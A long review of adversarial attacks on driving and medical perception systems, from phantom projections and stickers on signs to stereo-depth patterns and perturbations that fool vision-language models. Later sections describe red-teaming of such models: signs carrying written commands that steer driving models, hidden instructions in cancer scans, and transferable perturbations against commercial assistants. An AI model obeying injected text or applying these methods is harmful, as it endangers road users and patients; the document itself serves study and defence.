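In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues fooled cars with ordinary pictures of people and signs, shown for a fraction of a second. They tested a Tesla Model X with two generations of Autopilot hardware, HW 2.5 and HW 3, and a driver-assistance unit, the Mobileye 630. A projected image of a person made the Tesla brake, and projected lane markings made it steer towards oncoming traffic. The newer hardware also reacted to a stop sign inserted into a video advertisement. According to *Split-Second ‘Phantom’ Images Can Fool Tesla’s Autopilot*, a Wired article that Ben-Gurion University reprinted, a sign visible for 0.42 seconds reliably fooled the Tesla, and an eighth of a second was enough to fool the Mobileye unit.

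*Demo* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that used a 42-inch television in place of a billboard. A stop sign appeared in nine frames of a McDonald's advertisement, and a Tesla stopped in the middle of the road. The car's depth sensors could have shown that there was no solid sign, but its software acted on the camera's detection.

Both makers denied that this was a security flaw. According to the researchers' account in Threatpost's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By ‘Phantom’ Images*, Mobileye said its system had seen an image of a sign and was right to accept it. Tesla declined to comment on the earlier stop-sign tests because the researchers had manually switched on an experimental function. The researchers replied that the phantom person and lanes had worked without that function. Tesla later repeated that Autopilot requires an attentive driver.

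A phantom is an appearing attack but not an adversarial example in the narrow sense, because the network correctly recognises a picture of a stop sign. A more robust classifier would do the same. The error comes from treating every recognised sign as an instruction to the car.

### Thirty attacks on four recent cars

Each of these demonstrations used one or two systems, so they could not show how common the weakness was. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from best-selling brands, all from 2023 or 2024, in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They list five candidates (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but do not say which four they used, under an agreement with the makers.

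Car 1 recognised only stop signs, Cars 3 and 4 recognised only speed limits, and Car 2 recognised both, which gave five functions to attack. The researchers rebuilt three published hiding attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, because none had public code. They computed each attack on two publicly available detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, then used the resulting stickers as transfer attacks, giving 30 combinations of function, attack and detector. They drove past each sign three times at 5 mph (8 km/h) on the roof of a car park, and counted a success if the car failed to display the sign when the driver would need it.

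| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% on average | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from Car 2 on all three passes. No attack worked on the same car's speed-limit recognition. FTE had the best record in the literature, including a success against an unnamed commercial car, but had no effect on any of these four cars.

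The two averages measure different things, because the original papers mostly counted video frames on research models and Wang and colleagues counted complete passes by a car. Three passes per combination is also a small sample, since an attack that works half the time would fail all three in one case out of eight. But 28 of the 30 combinations failed on every pass, so a low overall success rate is well supported.

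The results do not cover white-box attacks, and the team tested only hiding attacks on the cars. The results also concern a driver-assistance display, not braking by a driverless car. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is optimistic because it counts all sales of all five candidate brands, although the team did not test all five and the models of a brand may not all have the same system.

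### Sign memory

Part of the gap may arise because some cars store a sign after it is out of view, a feature that earlier research had overlooked. Wang and colleagues showed each parked car a sign for 1 to 3 seconds, hid it for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove past the place where it had stood. Car 1 never responded to the hidden sign, but Cars 2, 3 and 4 did in every trial. They stored the sign and its location until they had passed it, whereas ordinary object tracking usually keeps an object for less than 3 seconds after the camera loses it.

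With this kind of memory, one detection is enough. Suppose a car has n separate chances to detect a sign as it approaches, and an attack succeeds at each with probability p, independently of the others. A hiding attack must succeed every time, while an appearing attack needs to succeed only once:

hiding: pⁿ

appearing: 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With n = 20, a hiding attack with a 90% chance of working at each moment succeeds against the whole system in 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of approaches. An appearing attack with a 10% chance of working at each moment succeeds in 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

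Real chances are not independent, because a sign looks much the same from one moment to the next. If each attack either succeeded or failed for the whole approach, the rates would stay at 90% and 10%. The true rates should usually lie between these and the rates for independent chances.

Speed also affects how often a hiding attack succeeds. If the car needs a full second to store a sign, it has about 22 chances to do so when approaching from 50 metres at 5 mph. At 25 mph it has four or five, and the 90% hiding attack would succeed in roughly 60% of approaches. The slow tests in the car park may therefore have understated how well hiding attacks would work on a street.

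Wang and colleagues applied a version of these formulas to attacks on research models, using success rates measured at different distances and averaging over normal road speeds. Even with white-box access, RP2's hiding rate fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, FTE's from 47.5% to 5.2%, and SIB's from 87.1% to 45.1%. SIB's appearing version looked about a third as effective as its hiding version under the usual measure, but with memory included it reached 87.6%, nearly twice the hiding rate. These rates are calculated, and nobody has yet confirmed the appearing rates on the four cars.

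Sign memory cannot fully explain the road results, because the only car that the attacks fooled had it and the one car without it resisted them all. Differences between the makers' detectors must also matter. Wang and colleagues suggest, for instance, that a maker who wants few false alarms may end up with a detector that is more likely to miss altered signs.

### When a missed sign leads to a violation

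Object tracking and the time available to brake give even a car without sign memory some protection. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured how often four detectors missed attacked stop signs at distances from 4 to 45 metres. They then ran a simulated car that missed the sign at the same rates. Its software included a standard tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo and a speed controller of the kind used in OpenPilot.

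The five attacks tested had model-level success rates from 5.2% to 71.2%, but none made the car run the stop sign in ten runs each at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

The highest success rate, 71.2%, was for RP2 against YOLO v2, but most of it came from distances that do not affect stopping. Five of the nine distance bands were beyond 20 metres, where the detector also missed the unaltered sign. Between 10 and 20 metres, it detected the attacked sign slightly more often than the unaltered one. At the distances that do affect stopping, the attack succeeded only 33.1% of the time.

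The relevant distances follow from the car's speed v and its deceleration a:

stopping distance = v² / 2a.

At 35 mph (15.6 m/s), a car braking hard at 6 m/s² stops in about 20 metres, so an attacker has to hide the sign until the car is closer than that. With gentler braking of 3.4 m/s², the car needs 36 metres, so the attack only has to work beyond that distance, where the sign looks smaller and is easier to hide. In the simulation, the unmodified FTE attack caused no violations with hard braking. With gentle braking, it caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracking settings and 50% with those of Autoware, another driving program.

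Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks around these distances. Earlier attacks had trained on all sign sizes equally often, but as a car approaches at constant speed, a sign stays near a given pixel size s for a time proportional to 1/s². The sign is therefore 30 pixels wide in about four times as many frames as it is 60 pixels wide. The researchers weighted the sizes accordingly and left out distances at which the car could no longer stop or could not yet detect the sign. The violation rate rose from zero to about 70% on average, ranging from 10% to 100% depending on the detector and speed.

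The reassuring results for stop signs did not extend to pedestrian detection, where attacks were dangerous without any redesign. An existing T-shirt pattern caused collisions in about 47% of simulated runs, and a redesigned version did so in about 82%. Depending on the detector, the original pattern caused collisions in 0% to 20% of runs at 25 mph and 60% to 100% at 35 mph.

The simulation may also have overstated the protection the tracker gives, because it dropped detections at random, independently in each frame. Apollo's tracker deletes an object after six misses in a row. If each frame has a 60% chance of a miss, the chance that any given six consecutive frames are all misses is less than 5%. Misses in real video tend to come in runs, so the tracker would delete the object more often.

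### Adding a second sensor

The phantom tests led to a dispute about whether more sensors would help. Charlie Miller, then the lead autonomous vehicle security architect at Cruise, told Wired that the attack would fail against most truly driverless cars because LiDAR measures distance, and a picture on a billboard has no depth. Ben Nassi replied that a car that ignores anything its other sensors do not confirm will probably have some accidents.

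Both points follow from the rule for combining sensors. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of fooling each of two sensors, independently. If the car reacts when either sensor reports an object, a hiding attack has to fool both and succeeds 9% of the time, while an appearing attack has to fool only one and succeeds 51% of the time. If the car reacts only when both sensors report an object, the hiding attack succeeds 51% of the time and the appearing attack 9%. Miller is right that LiDAR can expose a flat picture, but the car then needs a rule for what to do when the sensors disagree. An object shaped to fool the camera and LiDAR networks together defeats either rule.

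Cross-checking also depends on a correct depth measurement. Many robots and some cars estimate depth with a stereo camera, which has two lenses side by side. Software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted between them. With f as the focal length in pixels, B as the distance between the lenses and d as the shift,

depth = f·B / d.

*Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, September 2026) reported that simple repeating patterns can make this calculation go wrong. In a simplified example, a camera has f = 700 pixels and B = 0.12 metres, so f·B is 84, and a car 12 metres ahead produces a shift of 7 pixels. If stripes on the car's back repeat every 4 pixels, the software can match one stripe with its neighbour and measure a shift of 3 or 11 pixels instead. The car then appears to be 28 or 7.6 metres away.

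The attack made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer to the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera. Bhupathiraju and colleagues found that two standard matching algorithms and three neural networks were vulnerable, and also evaluated a model that combines stereo images with LiDAR. Existing defences did not stop the attack. At 40 km/h, the highest speed the researchers simulated, a car covers 20 metres in 1.8 seconds, so an error of that size could delay braking dangerously.

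University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes a test with a real vehicle in which researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. The pattern made part of the car seem closer than it was, and half a second of this triggered emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework. The attack succeeded at the system level, but against a research platform, not a production car with its maker's own software.

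The attack does not use gradients or a substitute model. A fence with regular bars can cause the same error, so makers have a reason to fix it even if they expect no attackers. The researchers propose measuring how similar the competing matches are and suppressing depth estimates that are unreliable by this measure.

### End-to-end driving models

Some newer systems replace the separate detector, tracker and planner with a single model that turns sensor data into a path or steering commands. These systems need closed-loop tests, in which each steering error changes the next camera images. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) ran such tests in the CARLA driving simulator on Transfuser and Interfuser, two models that combine camera and LiDAR data. They altered only the camera images.

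One attack blurred the images to imitate the effect of sound waves on a camera's stabiliser. Another added coloured stripes like those from electromagnetic interference, and a third used small perturbations to create false objects. The attacker could not query the driving models. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each violation, such as 0.6 for hitting a vehicle or 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits one vehicle and runs one red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42.

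| Camera attack | Transfuser score | Interfuser score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur, every frame | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Blur, every 4th frame | 18 | 26.1 |
| Blur, every 11th frame | 36 | 70 |
| False objects, budget 8, every frame | 5.4 | 50 |
| Severe stripes, every frame | 0.3 | 60 |
| Severe stripes, every 4th frame | 100 | 12.6 |

Continuous blur impaired both models even when their LiDAR was intact. Interfuser's performance usually dropped less than Transfuser's, and Sahu and colleagues credit its safety controller, which restricts what the model can make the car do. The controller also made Interfuser drive so cautiously that, even without an attack, it ran out of time with a quarter of the route left.

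Smaller differences in the table mean little. All the scores come from one route of 1,130 metres, on which running a single red light can lower the score by 30 points, and Transfuser still got a perfect score with severe stripes on every fourth frame. The score also mixes different kinds of failure. With severe stripes on every frame, Transfuser got stuck after about 3 metres without any recorded violation. With continuous blur, it covered 65% of the route but received a penalty as large as that for a dozen collisions with other vehicles. Both scores are close to zero, though the second failure is far more dangerous.

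Sahu and colleagues also trained a detector that compares neighbouring cameras and successive frames. It classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, but the only attacks in them were the three it was trained on. The researchers argue that it would be hard to shape sound or radio interference precisely enough to evade it. That argument does not apply to the false objects, which an attacker adds digitally, so the detector still needs testing against an adaptive attack.

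Two other studies used computed perturbations. In *Off the Rails* (2026), an adversarial patch caused collisions in all four end-to-end planners on one recorded drive. A patch with a random texture left their collision rates unchanged, so the failure depended on the optimised pattern. The adversarial patch did not make any planner leave the road or enter the wrong lane. *UniAda* (2026) computed a single perturbation for all images, too faint to notice, that disturbed steering and acceleration together. On three driving models, it caused steering errors 2.9 to 8.6 degrees larger than those from the closest earlier attack. Because this result measures wrong commands, it is weaker evidence about crashes.

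These models also make many mistakes when no one is attacking them. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a closed-loop benchmark, the best of five models, UniAD, completed only 47% of the scenarios successfully. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) made other cars drive aggressively without tampering with the camera images, and the performance of UniAD and another model, VAD, dropped markedly. An attacker may therefore be able to cause failures by driving aggressively near the car, without using an adversarial patch.

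### When the rest of the car protects it

A design that protects against hiding attacks often helps appearing attacks:

| Design choice | Hiding an object | Creating a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Remember a sign until the car has passed it | Harder | Easier |
| Keep tracking an object through short gaps | Harder | Easier |
| Wait for several detections before reacting | Easier | Harder |
| React if either sensor reports an object | Harder | Easier |
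| React only if both sensors agree | Easier | Harder |

The better choice depends on how bad each mistake would be. Missing a pedestrian is usually worse than braking for a phantom, so a car should react to a possible person on weak evidence, even though this makes false braking easier to cause. But the software can reasonably wait for a map to confirm a sign that raises the speed limit, because ignoring a genuine 85 mph sign only delays the passengers. The Teslas that McAfee tested accelerated based on one camera reading.

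None of these rules helps if the same error persists through every frame and affects every sensor, or if the car is going too fast to stop once it detects the object. The car is best protected when its checks would fail for different reasons and it still has room to brake.

The production cars tested depended partly on their drivers for safety, and Tesla and Mobileye both cited this in their replies. A driver who is watching the road can brake when cruise control speeds up for no reason. A driver behind a car that brakes suddenly has much less time to react, and a driverless car has nobody to take over.

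## Vision-language models in cars and clinics (2021 to 2026)

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and outputs text or driving actions. Researchers have proposed these models for cars because they may handle rare situations that a detector with a fixed list of objects would miss. In clinics, one model could describe many kinds of scan and answer a doctor's questions about them. These models have learned from much more varied data than the single-task networks targeted in earlier attacks, which gave some reason to hope they would be harder to fool.

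### How a small change can steer the whole answer

Most of these models have three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into lists of numbers called embeddings. A connecting layer converts the embeddings into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the picture and question together and writes the answer. The encoder is often CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, or a similar network trained to match pictures with captions. LLaVA, a widely used open model, joins CLIP to a language model called Vicuna (Gupta and Passerone, 2025, *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness*).

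The language model receives embeddings of an image, not its pixels. If a perturbation gives a photograph of one drug the embeddings of another, the model can reason correctly from those embeddings and still give dangerous advice. The attacker doesn't need to know in advance what the user will ask.

To compute such a perturbation, the attacker chooses a target picture t and looks for the altered image x that maximises

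Σ cos( f(x), f(t) ), with no colour value more than ε from the original,

where the sum runs over several public encoders f. The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. PGD can solve this, and using several encoders makes the result more likely to work on one the attacker has never seen.

### From open encoders to commercial models

In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (May 2026), Zhang and colleagues ran this attack for 15,000 steps on public CLIP models, usually with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and gave the resulting images to commercial models. "Laundering" here means using a trusted model's credibility to make a falsehood believable.

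In one test, they altered eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing, using the phrase "fake news" as the target. A phrase could serve as the target because CLIP represents text and pictures in the same space. They then asked each model five times whether each photograph was authentic. In another test, they altered portraits of ten public figures to resemble one another, which gave 90 pairs.

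| Model | Called a real photograph fake | Named the attacker's chosen person |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 100% (3 Pro Image Preview) | 22.2% (3.1 Pro) |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | Declines to identify people |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | Declines to identify people |

The four models that do identify people failed to recognise the real person in 84% to 96% of cases, so hiding an identity was much easier than substituting a chosen one.

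The medical example used Roaccutane, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. Zhang and colleagues altered a picture of the package to resemble a prenatal supplement and asked six models whether the product was safe in pregnancy. Five answered yes in all five attempts, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug. This attack needed a perturbation budget of 32/255, apparently because the models read the text on the package well. Even at smaller budgets, an attentive person can sometimes see traces of the target image.

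Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not prevent this attack, because the model is answering a harmless question but misidentifies what is in the picture. Asking for a longer answer sometimes makes the error easier to notice. When the researchers disguised the painkiller Tylenol as Roaccutane, Grok's full explanation named Roaccutane, which would alert a careful reader. When the prompt asked for a single sentence, the answer omitted the name.

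The versions tested were still vulnerable to adversarial examples despite their scale and broad training data. Several of their makers have since released new models, which may be more or less vulnerable.

### Patches in driving scenes

A roadside attacker has to confine the change to a patch. In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) computed patches on open encoders and inserted them into 992 photographs from a driving dataset, with a stop sign as the target. They used GPT-4o to choose surfaces where someone could plausibly put a patch. The attack succeeded on 40.3% of images with GPT-4o, compared with less than 2% for two older patch methods. It succeeded on 26.1% with GPT-4.1 and 14.5% with Claude Sonnet 4. Size did not reliably predict robustness among the open models. The attack succeeded on 38.4% of images with the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-v1.6, 37.2% with the 90-billion-parameter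 Llama 3.2 and 15.4% with the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL.

In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) tested three models built for driving in the CARLA simulator. They put one patch on a bus shelter to make the car accelerate towards a pedestrian on a crossing, and another on a billboard to make it turn into a concrete barrier. The attack took about 6,000 queries per patch and needed no access to the models' internals. Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD recommended the dangerous action in 76.0%, 73.5% and 75.0% of frames, compared with 3.8% to 6.3% without the attack. The errors lasted for six to eight sampled frames in a row, so a vote over a few frames would not have removed them.

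The success rate counts recommended actions, not collisions. The optimisation also allowed for shifts of only 5 pixels and brightness changes of 10%, a narrow range for a printed patch on a real street.

An overlapping group had reached a much more favourable conclusion a year earlier. In *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned six vision-language models to recognise signs, choose a steering direction and detect vehicles, then tested them against shadows on signs, dirty-looking patches on the road and camouflage on cars. Ordinary networks lost 33 to 73 percentage points of accuracy. According to the abstract, the vision-language models lost under 8% on average, though the detailed results for models trained on one task each show an average loss of nearly 9 points.

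Earlier researchers had developed all three attacks against conventional networks, and MohajerAnsari and colleagues describe no version optimised against the vision-language models. Their result is good evidence that old attacks transfer poorly to these models, but weak evidence that the models would withstand an attacker who targets them. The patches in CARLA, which targeted vision-language models, worked far better.

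Speed is another obstacle to using these models as a defence. LLaVA-7B took 851 milliseconds per image on a data-centre chip, and in that time a car at 50 km/h travels almost 12 metres. The newer NVILA took 80 milliseconds on similar hardware, within the usual 100-millisecond target, but a car's computer is less powerful.

A small network trained to imitate a large model avoids the delay. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tests such networks on a real 35 mph sign with two printed bars covering about 19% of it. Four networks trained this way classified the sign correctly in 12 of 16 photographs, compared with 6 of 16 for the same designs with ordinary training. All the photographs show the same sign, and the bars came from attacks on other models.

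### Instructions written on signs

Vision-language models process text in images, so an attacker can also use written words against them. In 2021, OpenAI researchers found that CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when someone stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on it. When the model controls a vehicle, an attacker can use text to give it commands.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) developed a method for finding signs that work. A language model proposes short commands, tries them on the target model and revises them after each failure. A search program then chooses the combination of phrase and colours that works best across several pictures of the scene. The attacker needs no access to the target model's weights but knows the instructions the developer gave it.

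The search matters because obvious signs often fail. In one street scene with pedestrians crossing, GPT-4o did not follow a sign reading "Proceed" but did follow the same word in different colours. In attacks meant to make the car proceed, well-chosen phrases in plain colours worked 66.2% of the time, and optimising the colours too raised this to 84.2%.

They tested the signs on DriveLM, a driving system that asks a vision-language model a series of questions about its camera images. On images not used to design the signs, GPT-4o chose the attacker's action 81.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% without a sign. The open model InternVL2.5 chose it 51.3% of the time with a sign and 33.1% without one, so many of its apparent failures were not caused by the attack. In a simulated emergency landing, a sign reading "Safe to land" drew a drone to a hazardous roof in 92% of runs.

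The physical test used a small robot car with another robot blocking its way. GPT-4o generated a command to proceed in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with a printed sign on the obstacle and 92.5% with a sign beside it. The corresponding rates for InternVL2.5 were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%. One GPT-4o answer included a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, followed by the conclusion, based on the sign, that it was safe. A blank sign as a control would strengthen the comparison, and none of this involved a full-size car.

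A better image encoder would not fix this, because the encoder already represents the sign correctly and the language model wrongly treats it as an order. Burbano and colleagues think their signs transferred better to GPT-4o because it reads text better. Filtering out all text would stop the attack, but a car has to obey a road worker holding a handwritten "Stop" sign. For the same reason, it cannot accept instructions only from authenticated people. The model or a separate safety rule therefore has to block instructions that don't make sense in the situation. For example, a rule against driving towards a detected pedestrian would block the command however the sign was worded, as long as the detector worked.

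Attackers can also target the text input. In *ReasonBreak*, Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) corrupted the written commands to Nvidia's Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, models that produce a written explanation and a driving path, without changing the camera images. They changed capitals, scrambled words and added wrong characters, much as faulty speech recognition might. In simulated drives, random corruptions caused a sustained departure from the correct path in up to 72% of cases. The often-quoted 89% figure is for altering the explanation on recorded scenes, where the attacker could try many corruptions.

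Changes in the explanation were only weakly related to those in the path, so a sensible explanation is poor evidence that the path is safe. Filtering the text with simple rules removed much of the problem and is far easier than cleaning a perturbed image.

### Scans with hidden changes or hidden text

Doctors can face both kinds of image attack. In 2025 Jan Clusmann and colleagues showed that commercial models followed instructions hidden in cancer images, including text too faint for people to notice easily. In a study published that December, *Adversarial vulnerability assessment of vision language models for healthcare*, Shiroshima and Takemoto (2025) compared such instructions with pixel perturbations. They used 18 cases of confirmed cancer, three each from CT, MRI, ultrasound, pathology, endoscopy and skin photography. MedGemma is Google's open medical model. The table shows attack success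 rates:

| Model | Inserted instructions | Perturbation transferred from open encoders |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 38% | 37% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 48% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 44% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 69% | 17% |

Perturbations made with full access to MedGemma succeeded more than 80% of the time. Claude 4.1 Opus was the most vulnerable to instructions but among the least vulnerable to perturbations, which fits the view that the two attacks exploit different weaknesses.

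The rates are very uncertain. If GPT-5's 44% means 8 of 18 cases, the plausible range is roughly 22% to 69%. The study is a conference abstract and does not report how often the models missed cancer in unaltered images. The instruction attacks also put some of the text in the prompt, so their results do not show how dangerous text hidden in a scan is by itself.

Hospitals, unlike cars, could use software to remove or flag text outside the expected labels, because there is no legitimate reason for a tumour scan to contain commands. Very faint text might escape the software. The scanner's digital signature would also expose text added to the file later.

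Giving a model a patient's records as well as an image can help protect it from attacks on the image. Mozhegova, Khattak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems*, tested classifiers that combined a chest X-ray network with a text network, rather than vision-language models that write answers. Under a PGD attack on the image at 8/255, the image network's F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell to 0, while the best combined model still scored 92.3%. But the text was the radiologist's own report, which often states the diagnosis. Attacking both inputs reduced that model's score to 31.3%.

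### Robust image encoders and their cost

Since perturbations exploit the encoder, developers can try to repair that part alone. Robust CLIP, which Matthias Hein and colleagues introduced in 2024, fine-tunes the encoder on attacked images without using labels. It minimises

E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖² ],

where f₀ is the original encoder, f the new one and δ the perturbation. The new encoder learns to give an attacked image nearly the same embedding that the old one gave the clean image. A language model built on the old encoder can therefore use the new one without retraining.

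Like other adversarial training, this defence requires extra computing and lowers accuracy somewhat on clean images. It also protects less well against perturbations larger than those used in training. The Roaccutane attack used a perturbation budget of 32/255. The training does not affect attacks that use readable instructions.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues report a much smaller loss of accuracy from adversarial training of whole vision-language models. On clean images, the accuracy of NVILA and Qwen-VL changed by at most 3 points, while two conventional sign classifiers lost about 21 and 28 points. However, the vision-language models' accuracy under attack also changed by at most 3 points. The test therefore doesn't show how much accuracy they would lose if trained strongly enough to stop an attack aimed at them.

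### Has the problem become harder?

The position paper *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2026), accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that attacks on language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older attacks on image models. "Harmful output" has no formal definition, whereas a wrong label does. Text is hard to search with gradients, and people still find better attacks than programs do. Evaluators often use another language model to judge the answers, and companies change their models without notice, so nobody can repeat the experiment.

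Rando and colleagues discuss several objections. One is that researchers may have moved from a toy problem to the real one, in which case slower progress doesn't mean failure. Another is that newer models seem harder to attack. Rando and colleagues reply that this is progress against average attacks, and that most models still fail against the best ones. Layers of filters can also reduce harm, but they make a system harder for outsiders to test.

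Their argument is about language models in general and applies only partly to cars and clinics. Pixel attacks on vision-language models still have a budget and usable gradients, and a collision or a missed tumour is easier to define than harmful text. But evaluation is still difficult. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to decide whether a model had called a photograph fake, and Teymoorianfard and colleagues used a language model to score changes in reasoning. Attacks that use written signs also have no natural budget, since any wording might work.

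Rando and colleagues recommend studying smaller problems with formal definitions. A driving model that chooses from a fixed list of actions would suit this approach, because testers could count wrong actions and collisions without using another model to interpret its answers.

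## Approving and running systems that contain a vulnerable model (2018 to 2026)

Regulators, car makers and hospitals have to decide whether to use image networks that a determined attacker can probably fool. The decision depends partly on how likely an attack is and partly on how much the rest of the system limits the damage.

### Do real attackers need adversarial examples?

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* sorts attackers by what they are free to change. Under the strictest rule, the attacker may change a given image only in ways that nobody could detect, which small L∞ budgets roughly represent. Other attackers only have to preserve the content. For example, someone streaming a pirated boxing match can crop the picture to get past copyright software, because the viewers don't mind. Others need only avoid suspicion, and some face no limit.

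Justin Gilmer, Ian Goodfellow and their co-authors looked for a real product that someone would want to attack under the strictest rule, which requires the change to be undetectable, and found none. An undetectable change might help an attacker deny the attack or continue it for longer, but a visible change would usually work. Even the example of a dishonest dermatologist who alters a photograph of a mole doesn't quite fit, because the insurer never sees the original and so cannot compare the two. The researchers also doubted that a sign classifier would be better overall if it resisted invisible changes but made more mistakes on ordinary signs.

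Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence of what attackers do in practice. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or involved gradients. They also obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 its detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found evasion tricks known for decades.

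Their explanation is that attackers choose whichever method works for the least money and effort, and that research papers measure both badly. In a 2021 competition to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their own knowledge of phishing. Of 88 papers on attacks against machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted people's time.

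Research papers had reported that black-box attacks on image classifiers succeeded more than 95% of the time with fewer than 1,000 queries. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* found these attacks less effective against real cloud services and attributed the difference to common mistakes in the papers. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined attacks that had been described as real-world cases and found that some were carried out by academics on real products without malice, while others would not have achieved a real attacker's goal. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, concluded that security incidents involving machine learning were less common than ordinary security incidents.

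In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated that there was no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade network intrusion detection. It cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this, so it adds little independent evidence.

The database search covered all sectors and found no confirmed harm from adversarial examples in cars or clinics. However, the search is now about four years old, and the database can include only incidents that somebody recognised and reported. A crash investigator might record a sticker attack as an ordinary failure to detect a sign, and a hospital might record a missed tumour as a diagnostic error. The search is therefore good evidence that these attacks were not common, but weak evidence that none had happened. Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

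### Reasons to prepare anyway

Cars and scanners often stay in use for ten years or more, so a maker has to consider people who have no motive to attack today but may have one later. Attacks may also become cheaper. Apruzzese and colleagues stress the cost of human expertise, and AI agents are starting to replace some of that expertise. By 2025, agents could break some published defences without expert help.

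A single pattern can also affect every car that runs the same software. Suppose 20,000 cars pass a junction each day and a sticker on a sign there fools the detectors in 2% of them, or 400 cars a day. If the sticker looks like graffiti, it might stay for months and affect 12,000 cars in the first 30 days. Removing the sign would affect all 20,000 cars a day, but someone would probably report it within hours.

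The attacker may not find such a sticker, since most of those Wang and colleagues tried had no effect on production cars. But the few that worked did so on every pass, and other cars with the same hardware and software would probably fail in the same way.

A third argument is that worst-case tests expose weaknesses that also cause accidents without an attacker. An ordinary fence, for example, can have the same effect on stereo cameras as the repeating patterns that fool them. This argument supports testing with altered scenes and missing signs more than testing with invisible noise. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* cites an experiment in which moving one object around in the background sometimes made a detector miss others, a kind of failure that testers can find without gradients.

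### A car wrapped to hide from Flock's cameras

Avoiding surveillance is the clearest recent example of a motive for attacking a vulnerable model. Flock sells roadside cameras that American police departments use to read number plates and identify cars by make, colour and visible damage. In August 2026 the security researcher Bill Swearingen covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a printed pattern and drove it past a Flock camera at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Cluley (2026) reports in *An "invisible" car?* that the camera recorded the car, but its detection software logged nothing.

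Swearingen's program generates a pattern, tests it on detection software and adjusts it if the software still detects the object. He says it made 31 million attempts over about a year, or roughly one per second. The search apparently did not need the detectors' gradients, which fits the argument of Apruzzese and colleagues.

Swearingen also claims that his patterns defeat 11 open-source detection algorithms, including the software behind Flock's readers. Cluley reports no independent test of this. Swearingen is keeping the strongest patterns offline so that camera makers cannot add them to their training data.

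Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* points out that the DEF CON demonstration was a single test, and a second one went less well. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) describes how Donut Media, a YouTube car channel, tried the wrap with Swearingen's project. The camera identified the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. Swearingen says the camera saves a photograph only if confidence is at least 75%. The camera still detected the car with the pattern on its bodywork, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view through them. The article gives no success rate over repeated passes.

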